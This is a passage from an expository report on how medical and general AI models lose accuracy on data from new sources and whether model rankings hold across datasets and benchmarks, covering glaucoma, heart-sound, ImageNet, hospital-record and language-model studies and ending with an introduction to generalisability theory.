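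The drop may still be an overestimate. None of the datasets identifies patients, so photographs of one person's two eyes may be split between the training and test sets, which would inflate the internal scores. Rahman and colleagues suspect this particularly of ACRIMA. Without ACRIMA, the mean drop between the other two datasets is 0.133. The 95% interval for the full drop is 0.135 to 0.286, but it reflects only the variation between three seeds, so it does not indicate how large the drop would be on a fourth dataset.

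The fall in AUC understates what a clinic would notice, because a clinic has to act on a threshold. Rahman and colleagues set each network's threshold on photographs from its own training source and kept it fixed. Sensitivity, the share of glaucoma photographs that a network flags, fell from 0.831 to 0.726. Specificity, the share of healthy photographs that it clears, fell from 0.870 to 0.506, so the networks flagged about half of the healthy eyes. Some of this decline may be due to arbitrary thresholds. Thirteen of the 15 networks trained on ACRIMA perfectly separated the healthy and glaucoma photographs used to set the threshold, so many thresholds worked equally well on them.

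A fixed threshold can also fail in the opposite direction. Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, trained a network to grade diabetic eye disease on the APTOS dataset and tested it on Messidor-2. Its sensitivity to disease serious enough for referral fell from 92.7% to 35.0%, while its specificity rose from 93.9% to 96.6%. The AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.795.

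### How much of the loss can be recovered?

Rahman and colleagues tried to correct the thresholds using labels for 10% of the photographs in the new dataset (48 to 70 images). Specificity rose from 0.506 to 0.670, but sensitivity fell from 0.726 to 0.609. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two, rose only from 0.616 to 0.639, and the interval for that gain includes zero. As with the chest X-ray networks, a new threshold could not improve the ranking. Boumeshed and colleagues measured agreement with the reference grades by weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It fell from 0.873 to 0.455 on the new dataset, and new cut-offs between the grades raised it only to 0.583.

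Training on two glaucoma datasets and testing on the third did not help on average. The AUC was 0.695, compared with 0.702 for networks trained on one dataset. Pooling gave an AUC 0.034 higher than training on the worse of the two datasets alone, and 0.048 lower than training on the better one. Pooling may still be a sensible precaution, since a team without labels from the new source can't know which of its own datasets is better to train on.

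Adjusting the colours helped more. When Rahman and colleagues matched the colour statistics of every photograph to the training dataset's average, the external AUC rose to 0.755 and the drop shrank by about a quarter, from 0.211 to 0.155. Strongly varying the colours at random during training worked about as well, with an AUC of 0.754, but a simpler correction of the colour balance did not help. Differences in appearance therefore seem to cause part of the drop, though most of it remained even with the best of the five adjustments they tried.

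Rahman and colleagues also tested all the networks on a fourth dataset, G1020, with 1,020 photographs. The mean AUC was 0.493, no better than guessing, and none of the repairs changed that. But when they trained the same five architectures on G1020 itself, those networks reached only 0.523 on its held-out photographs. The other networks' low scores on G1020 are therefore little evidence that they had learned nothing about glaucoma that carries over, although that would have been the natural conclusion if G1020 had been the only external dataset.

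Rahman and colleagues also used outlines supplied with G1020 to calculate the cup-to-disc ratio, a measurement of the optic nerve that doctors use to judge glaucoma. The ratio separated the two classes with an AUC of just 0.526. The labels may depend on information that isn't visible at the optic nerve, or the team's cropping may have made the relevant region too small. The researchers could not tell which, and they do not claim that the labels are wrong. They could distinguish a failure to transfer from a dataset that their methods could not learn only because they had also trained networks on G1020.

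### Two external tests that disagree

In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, Kutlu and Çolak (2026) trained nine neural networks to detect abnormal heart sounds in CirCor, a dataset of recordings from children. They then ran the networks unchanged on two other datasets. CinC 2016 combines 3,240 recordings, mostly of adults, from six collections made with different equipment. Yaseen 2018 has 1,000 clean recordings from online and textbook sources, 800 of them from patients with one of four heart-valve diseases. The table gives the AUCs.

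| Network | CirCor (internal) | CinC 2016 | Yaseen 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-BiLSTM | 0.903 | 0.727 | 0.806 |
| Hybrid-KAN | 0.900 | 0.571 | 0.909 |
| Hybrid-MLP | 0.889 | 0.508 | 0.882 |
| MaxViT | 0.865 | 0.729 | 0.821 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.862 | 0.738 | 0.485 |
| PCG-MambaConformer | 0.862 | 0.601 | 0.985 |
| 1D-CNN | 0.832 | 0.513 | 0.891 |
| 2D-CNN | 0.830 | 0.667 | 0.255 |
| ResNet1D | 0.823 | 0.579 | 0.852 |

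The internal scores range narrowly, from about 0.82 to 0.90. All nine networks did worse on CinC, where the best scored 0.738. Four of the nine did better on Yaseen than on the internal dataset, and Kutlu and Çolak's own design, PCG-MambaConformer, scored 0.985 there.

Testing on a single external dataset would have been misleading here, making some models look too good and others too bad. Yaseen alone would have suggested that PCG-MambaConformer transfers almost perfectly, and CinC alone that it does little better than guessing. EfficientNet-B0 would have looked worthless on Yaseen, although no other network did better on CinC. *Discrimination of ground‐glass nodular lung adenocarcinoma pathological subtypes via transfer learning* (2023) provides a smaller example. Its model for lung cancer scans did about as well, by one measure, on one external dataset as on its internal test, but significantly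 worse on another external dataset.

Kutlu and Çolak attribute the 0.985 to Yaseen's clean, curated recordings and consider CinC the more realistic test. When they retrained two of the networks on CinC, these scored 0.93 and 0.94 on Yaseen but only 0.68 and 0.61 on CirCor. Yaseen was easy whichever dataset the networks were trained on, which supports their view. Yaseen's labels are also closer in meaning to CirCor's. CirCor's labels mark heart murmurs, and the valve diseases in Yaseen produce murmurs, whereas the abnormal recordings in CinC include conditions such as coronary artery disease that often produce none.

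But silent disease can't easily explain the whole drop in performance on CinC. Kutlu and Çolak fitted a simple classifier to the features that PCG-MambaConformer computes from each recording, using CinC's own labels. It reached an AUC of 0.925 on held-out recordings, compared with 0.601 for the network trained on CirCor. The features evidently contained most of the information needed to separate CinC's classes, but the network had learned to use them in a way that didn't work well on CinC. The 0.925 may be too high, because CinC doesn't identify patients, so recordings from the same person could appear in both the training and test data.

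A new threshold would help more on Yaseen than on CinC. On Yaseen, Hybrid-MLP had an AUC of 0.882 but flagged only 0.4% of the abnormal recordings at the standard threshold. With the best threshold for Yaseen, it would have flagged 82% of them and correctly classified 98.5% of the normal ones. On CinC, the best threshold raised balanced accuracy by only 0.022 on average, because the networks ranked the recordings poorly.

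### What the reviews report

Reviews of many studies tend to report smaller losses. Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found 77 deep-learning studies published between 2015 and 2019 that allowed a direct comparison of internal and external performance. External performance was 6% lower on average, and the changes ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. In 60 of the 77 studies, the fall was 10% or less. The studies used different measures, including AUC and accuracy, so the average is only a rough guide.

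Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found six newer studies that met their criteria. They report a median fall in AUC of about 0.03, but only four of the six studies gave an AUC for both tests. They also conclude that specificity falls more than sensitivity. The evidence for this is weak. It comes mainly from one neck-fracture detector, whose specificity fell from 94% to 70% on older trauma patients, and specificity rose in two of the other studies. An earlier review that they cite was broader. Of the 86 radiology algorithms it covered, 81% did worse on external data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC.

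For fracture detection on CT scans, sensitivity was lower in external tests than in internal ones, while specificity was about the same. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports a pooled sensitivity of 0.94 for 14 studies with internal tests and 0.85 for 16 studies with external tests. Specificity was 0.91 and 0.92, respectively. The two groups were different studies of different models, so the gap in sensitivity doesn't show how much any one model's performance fell.

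*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviews 264 studies. Only 20 had an external test, and ten of those gave comparable internal and external results for the same model. Performance on the external data fell in eight and rose in two. Six of the ten reported accuracy, with changes ranging from a 29-point drop to a 1.8-point rise. The 29-point drop, from 96% to 67%, was measured on just 40 brain scans. The external accuracy therefore has a margin of about 15 points either way, but even the top of that range is far below 96%.

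Models sometimes perform about as well or better on a second dataset. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (2026), a review of models for a cancer of the eye, describes three external tests. The AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 in the first, fell from 0.885 to 0.880 in the second, and rose from 0.849 to 0.861 in the third. The reviewers suggest that differences between the patient groups may explain the first rise. In the third test, the model ranked the new patients slightly better, but its predicted risks fitted them less well.

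### The average and the next hospital

Even a well-measured average loss may be a poor guide to the loss in any particular new setting. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies of models that diagnose lupus, an autoimmune disease, or its complications. The 20 studies with only an internal test had an average sensitivity of 0.92 and an average specificity of 0.94. The nine with an external test averaged 0.90 and 0.92. On these averages alone, both measures seem to fall by about two percentage points on data from a new source.

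For the sensitivity in the nine external studies, Wang and colleagues calculate two intervals. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.77 to 0.96 and describes the uncertainty about the average. The 95% prediction interval runs from 0.32 to 0.99 and describes where the true sensitivity would probably lie in one new study of a similar kind. In their simplest form, the confidence interval and the prediction interval are

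$$\hat\mu \pm t \cdot SE(\hat\mu) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat\mu \pm t\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + SE(\hat\mu)^2}$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the average over the studies, $SE(\hat\mu)$ is its standard error, and $t$ is a multiplier that is close to 2 when there are many studies and larger when there are few. The prediction interval also includes $\hat\tau$, the estimated standard deviation of the true results from one study to the next. (Statisticians usually do the calculation on a logarithmic scale that keeps the limits between 0 and 1.)

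More studies would reduce $SE(\hat\mu)$ but not the real differences between settings. Suppose a model had a sensitivity of 0.99 in half of all hospitals and 0.81 in the other half. A thousand studies would estimate the average of 0.90 very precisely, but a hospital considering the model still wouldn't know whether to expect 0.99 or 0.81.

The range from 0.32 to 0.99 comes from nine studies that used different models for several diagnostic tasks, so it does not show how much one lupus model's performance would vary between hospitals. Nine is also a small number of studies from which to estimate $\tau$. Some of the variation does not come from changing the data source, since the prediction interval for all 29 studies, most of which had only an internal test, already runs from 0.56 to 0.99.

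Wang and colleagues nevertheless classify the variation between the external studies as low because $I^2$, which estimates the share of the observed variation that is not due to chance, was 38%. $I^2$ can be low when the individual studies are small and noisy, even if the true results differ widely, so Wang and colleagues rely on the prediction interval instead.

### Are the published drops too small or too large?

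Teams with strong results may be more willing to run an external test, and teams with disappointing external results may not publish them. Either habit would make the published drops too small. Kelly and colleagues suspected publication bias because so many models in their review did well on both internal and external tests, and Pinto Neto and Pinho warn that the studies reporting both figures are self-selected. Some evidence suggests that strong internal results don't prompt external tests. In the Parkinson's review, studies with an external test reported much the same accuracies as studies without one. However, only 19 externally tested studies gave an accuracy, and the comparison can't detect external tests that researchers ran but left out of the paper.

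Inflated internal scores have the opposite effect. Pinto Neto and Pinho describe a critique of brain-scan studies that put slices of the same person's scan in both the training and the test data. This mistake raised measured accuracy about 26 points above the true figure of about 67%. A model with such an internal score would appear to lose about 26 points at a second hospital even if the patients and scanners there were just like those at the first.

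The way researchers prepare the new data also matters. Boumeshed and colleagues applied a contrast adjustment to all their eye photographs. When they left it out for Messidor-2 only, weighted kappa on that dataset fell from 0.455 to 0.326. Someone who overlooked the missing step would have blamed the whole loss on the new source. The glaucoma and retinopathy teams both used standard networks and set out to study how performance degrades. Developers who worked harder to make a model robust might lose less, so these two studies are poor guides to the typical loss.

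### Does the internal score predict the drop?

In the glaucoma grid, the training sources with higher internal scores had larger drops. This follows from arithmetic, because the drop is the internal score minus the external score, and the external scores hardly differed (0.681 for networks trained on ACRIMA, 0.675 for RIM-ONE DL and 0.750 for ORIGA). It is more useful to check whether sources with higher internal scores also had higher external scores. ORIGA had the lowest internal score but the highest external score.

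Internal and external AUC were also almost unrelated among the nine heart-sound networks. The rank correlation between them (1 means identical order, 0 means no relation) is about 0.03 for CinC and 0.16 for Yaseen. Nine networks with such similar internal scores aren't enough to show whether the two are related in general. Kutlu and Çolak also tried two older methods, which had internal AUCs of only 0.67 and 0.69. Their AUCs on CinC were about 0.3, lower than any of the networks'. Poor internal scores therefore did predict poor external ones here, even though small differences between good scores predicted little.

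Internal and external scores can move in opposite directions. In 131 CirCor recordings, the annotators could not decide whether there was a murmur, and Kutlu and Çolak had counted these as abnormal. When they removed these recordings and retrained CNN-BiLSTM, its internal AUC rose from 0.903 to 0.965, partly because the internal test was now easier. Its external AUC fell from 0.727 to 0.662 on CinC and from 0.806 to 0.483 on Yaseen.

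Models with similar internal scores have also performed very differently on external data. In the Parkinson's review, one brain-scan model went from 96.4% on internal data to 98.2% on external data, while another fell from 96.0% to 67%. Boumeshed and colleagues reported an internal kappa of 0.873 and an external kappa of 0.455. An earlier study they cite, which used the same two eye datasets, reported 0.896 and 0.642.

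Subtracting a standard amount from the lung classifier's 85% therefore won't give a reliable estimate of its accuracy at a second hospital. Its accuracy is more likely to fall than rise, given that 81% of the radiology algorithms did worse on external data, but the internal score gives little indication of how far it will fall.

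## Does the ranking of models carry over to other datasets?

A team that only needs to choose between lung classifiers doesn't need their scores to hold at a second hospital, as long as the best classifier is still the best there. In some well-known experiments, models kept their ranking on a new dataset even though their scores fell. In others, choosing different datasets changed which model ranked first. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared different things.

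### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Kendall's tau measures how far two datasets put the same models in the same order. It considers every pair of models and checks whether both datasets place the same one ahead. If $C$ pairs agree, $D$ pairs disagree, and there are $n$ models,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 when two datasets rank the models in the same order, −1 when the order is reversed, and 0 when as many pairs of models disagree as agree. Suppose four lung classifiers score 85%, 82%, 78% and 70% at the first hospital, and 73%, 74%, 69% and 60% at the second. Five of the six pairs keep their order and one, the top two classifiers, swaps, so tau is $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67. Without ties, the share of pairs that agree is $(1+\tau)/2$, here 83%.

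Tau would also be 0.67 if the bottom two had swapped instead, but only a swap at the top would matter to a hospital that wants the best classifier. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of 29 language models, therefore also counts how many models are in the top three or top five of both rankings. It uses tau-b, a version of tau that corrects for ties, which are common when a test has few questions.

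A high tau also means little when there are few models. With four models ranked at random, tau would be 0.67 or higher one time in six.

### ImageNet with new photographs

In the usual version of ImageNet, a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. By 2019 researchers had competed on the same test photographs for almost a decade and had often tuned their models on them, so later models might have adapted to those particular images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took images from the same website, Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. They also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures.

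Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the order hardly changed, although the comparison included more than 60 ImageNet models. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was 64th on both sets of photographs, and the much better ResNet-152 was 21st on both. A straight line predicted the new ImageNet accuracy well from the old one (both in per cent):

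$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

Because the slope is above 1, a 5-point lead on the old photographs became a lead of about 5.5 points on the new ones. If later models had merely adapted to the old test set, their lead over earlier models should have shrunk.

PNASNet dropped from first to third on the new photographs, and NASNet rose from fourth to first. However, only 0.4 points had separated the two on the old photographs. On the new ones, both scored 72.2% after rounding, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way. The test set is too small to determine which of two such closely matched models is more accurate.

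Recht and colleagues could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. This suggests that the new photographs differed mainly in being harder for all the models alike. The change of dataset was mild, since the website, categories and labelling procedure stayed the same. The lung team could run a similar test by labelling a new batch of scans from its own hospital, but scans from a second hospital would differ in many more ways.

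### Methods retrained on different images

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) removed those similarities in *ImageNot*. Their dataset matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each, but has little else in common with it. Its categories are more or less arbitrary nouns that ImageNet does not use. A program chose the images from a huge collection of web pictures by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and no person checked the labels. A network trained to tell ImageNet pictures from ImageNot pictures was right 97% of the time.

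To test whether models rank in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet, the researchers trained nine architectures from scratch on ImageNot, ranging from AlexNet to designs from the early 2020s, and took the ImageNet results from published networks. Because they already knew the ImageNet order, they might have been tempted to keep adjusting a network until it reached its expected rank. To prevent this, they fixed the tuning rules in advance and gave every architecture the same budget.

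The nine networks ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet, which would happen by chance once in 362,880 times. Accuracy ranged from 57% for AlexNet to 85% for the best network on ImageNet, and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, which is noisier. On both datasets, the best network was right about 1.5 times as often as AlexNet.

A perfect match probably took a little luck, because two pairs of architectures had very similar ImageNet accuracies. If chance decided the order within each pair, both pairs would match the ImageNet order one time in four. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the nine architectures on CIFAR-10, with three runs each, the order held on average, but the error bars of most of the best networks overlapped. Still, the broad result is strong. The ranking of a decade of architectures did not depend on ImageNet's particular categories, or even on clean labels.

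Whether the ranking carries over may depend on having enough training data. ImageNot has about a million images, far more than most specialised datasets. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 networks on 12 other image datasets, including photographs of food, birds and cars. When they took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on each dataset, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with average accuracy on the 12 datasets. When they trained the same architectures from scratch on each dataset, the correlation was only 0.55. This from-scratch correlation was 0.86 for the larger datasets, but only 0.29 and not statistically significant for the seven with fewer than 10,000 examples. The lung dataset, with 1,600 training scans, would be among the small ones.

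### Twelve algorithms and two hospital datasets

Pollet and McDermott (2026) ran a similar comparison on medical records in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*. They re-implemented 12 algorithms with the help of AI coding agents and trained each separately on two datasets. MIMIC-IV has records of 364,627 patients from Boston, and NWICU has 25,923 from Northwestern in the Chicago area.

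Each dataset had 20 prediction tasks. Experts wrote ten to be medically useful, such as predicting kidney injury or readmission to hospital. A program generated the other ten by picking a random event from the records, such as a chloride test, and a random time within which to predict whether it would happen. Ranking the algorithms by their average AUC on each set of ten tasks in each dataset gives four rankings. For each pair of rankings, the table shows the share of algorithm pairs that both rankings put in the same order.

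| One ranking | Other ranking | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, random tasks | NWICU, random tasks | 92% |
| MIMIC-IV, random tasks | MIMIC-IV, expert tasks | 91% |
| MIMIC-IV, expert tasks | NWICU, expert tasks | 89% |
| MIMIC-IV, expert tasks | NWICU, random tasks | 86% |
| MIMIC-IV, random tasks | NWICU, expert tasks | 80% |
| NWICU, expert tasks | NWICU, random tasks | 76% |

All six figures are significantly above the 50% expected by chance. One algorithm, which builds decision trees from millions of simple features of each record, came first in all four rankings, and the same three algorithms always came last. Most of the changes in rank were among the algorithms in between. The lowest agreement was between the two kinds of task within NWICU, so changing the kind of task can reorder algorithms at least as much as changing the hospital.

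These rankings average over ten tasks, but a hospital often needs one particular prediction. On individual expert-written tasks, 15.2% of comparisons in MIMIC-IV and 16.7% in NWICU went against the average order. ICU-XGBoost, a tree-based algorithm that uses a small set of features chosen by clinicians, is an extreme case. On NWICU, it had the highest AUC of the 12 algorithms for predicting acute kidney injury (0.859) but ranked tenth for predicting readmission within 30 days (0.616, compared with 0.770 for the best algorithm).

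Some of these reversals are due to chance. The kidney task had only 79 positive cases in its test data, too few to show that 0.859 is really better than the runner-up's 0.844. But the readmission task had 1,635, and the gap between ICU-XGBoost and the winner on that task is far too large to be chance.

Pollet and McDermott call this dependence on the task an interaction. They attribute about 24% of the variation in AUC to it on expert-written tasks and less than 10% on random ones. The equivalent for datasets is the model-by-dataset interaction, the part of a model's advantage that doesn't carry over to other datasets.

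Pollet and McDermott compared rankings of algorithms on six medical questions that could be answered with either dataset. The most relevant figure for someone with one dataset and one task is the average tau between the two datasets' rankings for the same question, which was 0.60. At that level, about one pair of algorithms in five is ranked in the opposite order. Rankings for two different questions of the six agreed less, with an average tau of 0.44.

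The study used only two datasets, both from American hospitals, and trained each algorithm only once per task. Some questions treated as the same were defined slightly differently in the two datasets. Pollet and McDermott call their conclusions about other datasets preliminary.

### Choosing the tests, and choosing them after the results

SuperGLUE is a set of eight English-language tests that researchers used to rank language models by average score. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) re-ranked 55 models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tests. Six different models came first in at least one ranking, and the top three places were filled in almost 60 different ways.

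The second figure is less serious than it sounds, because even a swap between the second and third models counts as a new order. A few closely matched models can therefore produce many orders, and close matches are likely here because many of the 55 models were variations on a single design. Whichever four tests were used, the winner was always one of the same six models. The eight tests also set different tasks, so this experiment is better evidence about changing the task than about changing the dataset for one task. But it does show that a claim to be the best model can depend on which tests someone happened to include.

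Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, investigated how much a researcher could gain by choosing datasets to suit a method. They ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets, covering subjects such as tourism, road traffic and retail sales, and searched for the datasets that favoured each method most. Papers on new forecasting methods typically use between three and six datasets. With three datasets, 54% of the methods could come first and 92% could finish in the top three. With four, 46% could come first and 77% could finish in the top three. With six, 77% could still finish in the top three.

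These percentages count every method that won on at least one of the 715 possible sets of four datasets out of 13, so they don't measure how often an honest comparison goes wrong. Roque and colleagues report that going from three datasets to six reduces by about 40% the risk of naming the wrong method as best.

They also found that some methods depend on the dataset much more than others. Informer and TCN, two neural networks, ranked anywhere from first to last. ETS, a much older statistical method, usually did well, except on one dataset where it came 12th.

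*The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) shows that choosing which datasets to report can make even a pointless method look good. The archive is a collection of datasets for classifying time series such as heartbeats. The paper starts from a simple baseline that gives each series the label of the most similar series in the training data. Its "new" method does the same after deleting the first quarter of every series. The new method beat the baseline on all 20 datasets selected for the comparison. On the 85 datasets then in the archive, it won on 19 and lost or drew on 66, counting as a win only a cut in the error rate of at least one percentage point. On one dataset, its error rate was 23 points higher than the baseline's.

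The trick worked because Dau and colleagues chose the datasets after seeing the results. In a random sample of 20 datasets, the method would have won on four or five, and its weakness would have been clear. On one dataset chosen at random, it would have had a 19 in 85 chance (22%) of winning. A researcher whose field has only one dataset can't choose a favorable one, but also can't tell whether that dataset is among the 22% on which a weak method wins.

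### Widely spaced and closely matched models

The ImageNet experiments compared models from a decade of rapid progress, some more than 25 points apart. Developers more often want to know whether a new model beats last year's, and the two may differ by a single point.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, took 19 networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further on six datasets collected for practical purposes. The networks' ImageNet accuracies ranged from 57% to 83%, and the more accurate ones tended to do better on the new datasets too. This relationship was much weaker among the networks with ImageNet accuracies above 70%. In the table, the slope is the number of points gained on the new dataset for each extra point on ImageNet, with every measure put on a scale from 0 to 100.

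| Dataset | What the networks classify | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Wild animals | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| SIIM-ISIC | Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava | Leaf diseases | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| APTOS | Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EuroSAT | Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

A correlation tends to fall when the models become more alike, because the same amount of noise then hides the smaller real differences between them. A slope doesn't shrink for that reason, so the almost flat slopes suggest that later improvements on ImageNet led to very little improvement on four of the six datasets.

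On EuroSAT the networks already scored between about 98% and 99.4%, which left little room for improvement. That can't explain the result on APTOS, where other changes did help. Varying the colours and shapes of the training images more strongly raised agreement with the doctors' grades by about 0.03 on the kappa scale. With that change, larger images and extra training data, the relatively small ResNet-50 reached 0.896 in the competition's official test, while the deeper ResNet-152 reached 0.890.

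Close matching doesn't fully explain the difference, because Kornblith and colleagues' 16 networks were also all between 71.6% and 80.8% on ImageNet, and they still found a correlation of 0.96. Fang and colleagues think the origin of the images made the difference, because all 12 of the earlier datasets came from the web, like ImageNet. Averaging probably matters too. The 0.96 is for accuracy averaged over 12 datasets, which evens out much of what is peculiar to each one, whereas each row of the table describes a single dataset.

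Rankings of the best models can also become less reliable even when the images stay the same. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports model scores under more accurate labels for ImageNet's test photographs. In the weaker half of the models, each extra point under the old labels corresponded to 0.86 points under the new ones. The two scores were less closely related among the best models, several of which agreed with the new labels more often than the old labels did. For models that good, a higher score under the old labels may partly reflect how well a model reproduces the mistakes in those labels.

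Small leads on one dataset can disappear on another, even if researchers retrain every method on the new dataset. The four classifiers of AI-written text described earlier scored within 2 points of each other when trained and tested on the PAN dataset. When they were trained and tested on COLING instead, three of the six pairs switched order, which gives a tau of 0, and the best classifier on PAN came third.

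But a reversal in ranking can be as uncertain as the original lead. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) compares the overall ranking of methods for finding the cause of faults in large software systems with their results on 11 subsystems. Only two reversals of the overall order had a confidence interval that ruled out a tie, and only one remained after a correction for the number of comparisons. Counting every change of order as evidence against rankings would therefore exaggerate how unstable they are.

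### Retrained methods and fixed models

Salaudeen and Hardt, like Pollet and McDermott, retrained every method on the new data. A hospital that buys a finished classifier usually won't retrain it, so it needs to know whether the ranking of finished models carries over to its own data.

Kornblith and colleagues found a reason to doubt that the ranking carries over. In one experiment, they used fixed ImageNet networks to turn pictures into lists of features, and trained only a simple classifier on those features. When they had trained all the networks on ImageNet with the same settings, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with average accuracy on the 12 other datasets. But when they used the versions that developers had published, the correlation was low and not statistically significant.

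The cause was a few training settings that differed between the published networks. One of them was label smoothing, which trains a network to give less extreme probabilities. These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than 1 point, but their effect on the other datasets was about as large as the difference between the worst and the best of the 16 architectures. Two trained models with nearly equal scores on one dataset can therefore differ greatly on others.

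*LOVM* (2023) reports a similar problem with fixed models that match pictures to written descriptions. Ranking them by ImageNet accuracy gives the same order for every new dataset, but their actual order changed from one dataset to the next. The heart-sound networks in the previous section were also fixed, and their internal and external rankings were almost unrelated.

Recht and colleagues also tested fixed networks, but the ranking held, probably because the new photographs were harder for every network in much the same way. A change that affects some models more than others can reorder them.

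*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) cites an example of each. In a benchmark for predicting which drugs act on which proteins, a harder set of negative examples lowered the AUC of every model but left the two trained models in the same order. In another study, researchers made question sets harder by filtering them against one particular model. The sets became harder for every model, but the resulting order depended on which model they had used as the filter. One model also lost places when the filter was the base model from which it had been built. (The scores moved closer to chance as well, which may account for some of the reordering.)

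### Rankings of language models

Comparisons between general-purpose language models are usually comparisons of fixed models. How well their rankings agree depends heavily on how similar the benchmarks are.

*Benchmark^2* (2026) finds high agreement between most mathematics benchmarks. The exception is AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American school competition, whose tau with the others is about 0.62 to 0.71. The study attributes the lower agreement to the set's unusual difficulty. Its small size probably also contributes, because with only 30 problems, one lucky answer raises a model's score by more than 3 percentage points.

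Agreement can be much lower between tests of different abilities. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested language models on conversations in European languages and compared its ranking of five of them with their rankings on other benchmarks. Tau was 0.60 with LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, 0.40 with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 0.00 with BrowseComp, which tests research on the web. The study acknowledges that these figures are only descriptive with five models. A random ranking would reach 0.60 or more about 12% of the time.

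Two benchmarks can rank models differently even if they are meant to test the same thing. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares ten language models on cybersecurity tasks. A single underlying factor accounts for 95% of the variation in their accuracy, yet two benchmarks on rating the severity of software vulnerabilities ranked the models quite differently, with a rank correlation (tau-b) of 0.29. For two tests of identifying the attacker, it was 0.24. The tasks may consistently separate strong models from weak ones but rank similar models differently. The paired benchmarks also had different rules for extracting answers from responses, accepting alternative names, and awarding points, so some of the differences in ranking may come more from the scoring program than from the models' knowledge of cybersecurity.

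Models may change places at the top of the ranking or further down, depending on where their scores are close. In *Gold vs. Translation*, which compares benchmarks written in a language with substitutes such as translations, the top models were far enough ahead to keep their order, while those in the middle and lower down often swapped. Tau for the whole list would understate how safely a user could pick the best model in that case. On the re-collected ImageNet, the top models swapped because they were almost tied, while the differences further down the list were large enough to keep the order more stable.

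Rankings also disagree because some models have had more practice with a task than others. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) shows that models rank differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematical word problems. The two rankings agreed much better after every model was given practice on the task, through a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training set. This fits the results for retrained methods, and it suggests that part of a language model's lead on one benchmark comes from familiarity with that kind of question. The ranking after practice is more useful for choosing a model to train further, and the ranking without it is more useful for choosing a model to use as it is.

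An overall ranking can also hide differences that matter to a particular user. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) calculates separate rankings for combinations of language and task, such as creative writing in Portuguese, and compares them with rankings for random groupings. The estimated chance that one model beats another is more often close to 0 or 1 in the language and task rankings than in the random ones. Two models that are nearly tied on an overall leaderboard may therefore each be clearly better than the other in some languages or tasks.

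## Can a larger test set make up for having only one source?

The lung team would probably find it easier to get more scans from its own hospital than to find a second hospital. With 40,000 test scans instead of 400, the margin of error on its 85% would shrink from 3.5 points to 0.35. The team would then know almost exactly how accurate the classifier is on that hospital's scans. But it would learn much less about whether the classifier beats its rivals elsewhere, because every extra scan comes from the same hospital.

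Generalisability theory estimates how much less. The educational psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on the dependability of behavioural measurements. A pupil's exam mark depends on the pupil's ability, the questions and the examiner. The theory estimates how much each contributes to the differences between marks, and uses this to predict how well the order of the pupils would hold with other questions or examiners. In AI, models take the place of pupils. *AI Cartography* (2026), for instance, applies the theory to rankings of models by their average score over six benchmarks, and treats anything that changes a model's rank between benchmarks as error.

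### Three parts of a score

Suppose several models answer the same items in several datasets, and write $X_{mdi}$ for the result of model $m$ on item $i$ of dataset $d$. Some datasets and items are harder than others, but that affects all the models alike and cancels out when they are compared. What remains has three parts:

$$X_{mdi} = q_m + g_{md} + e_{mdi}$$

Here $q_m$ is the model's lasting quality, the advantage it keeps on every dataset. The model-by-dataset interaction, $g_{md}$, is the advantage it has only on this dataset. Item noise, $e_{mdi}$, is everything specific to one answer, including luck.

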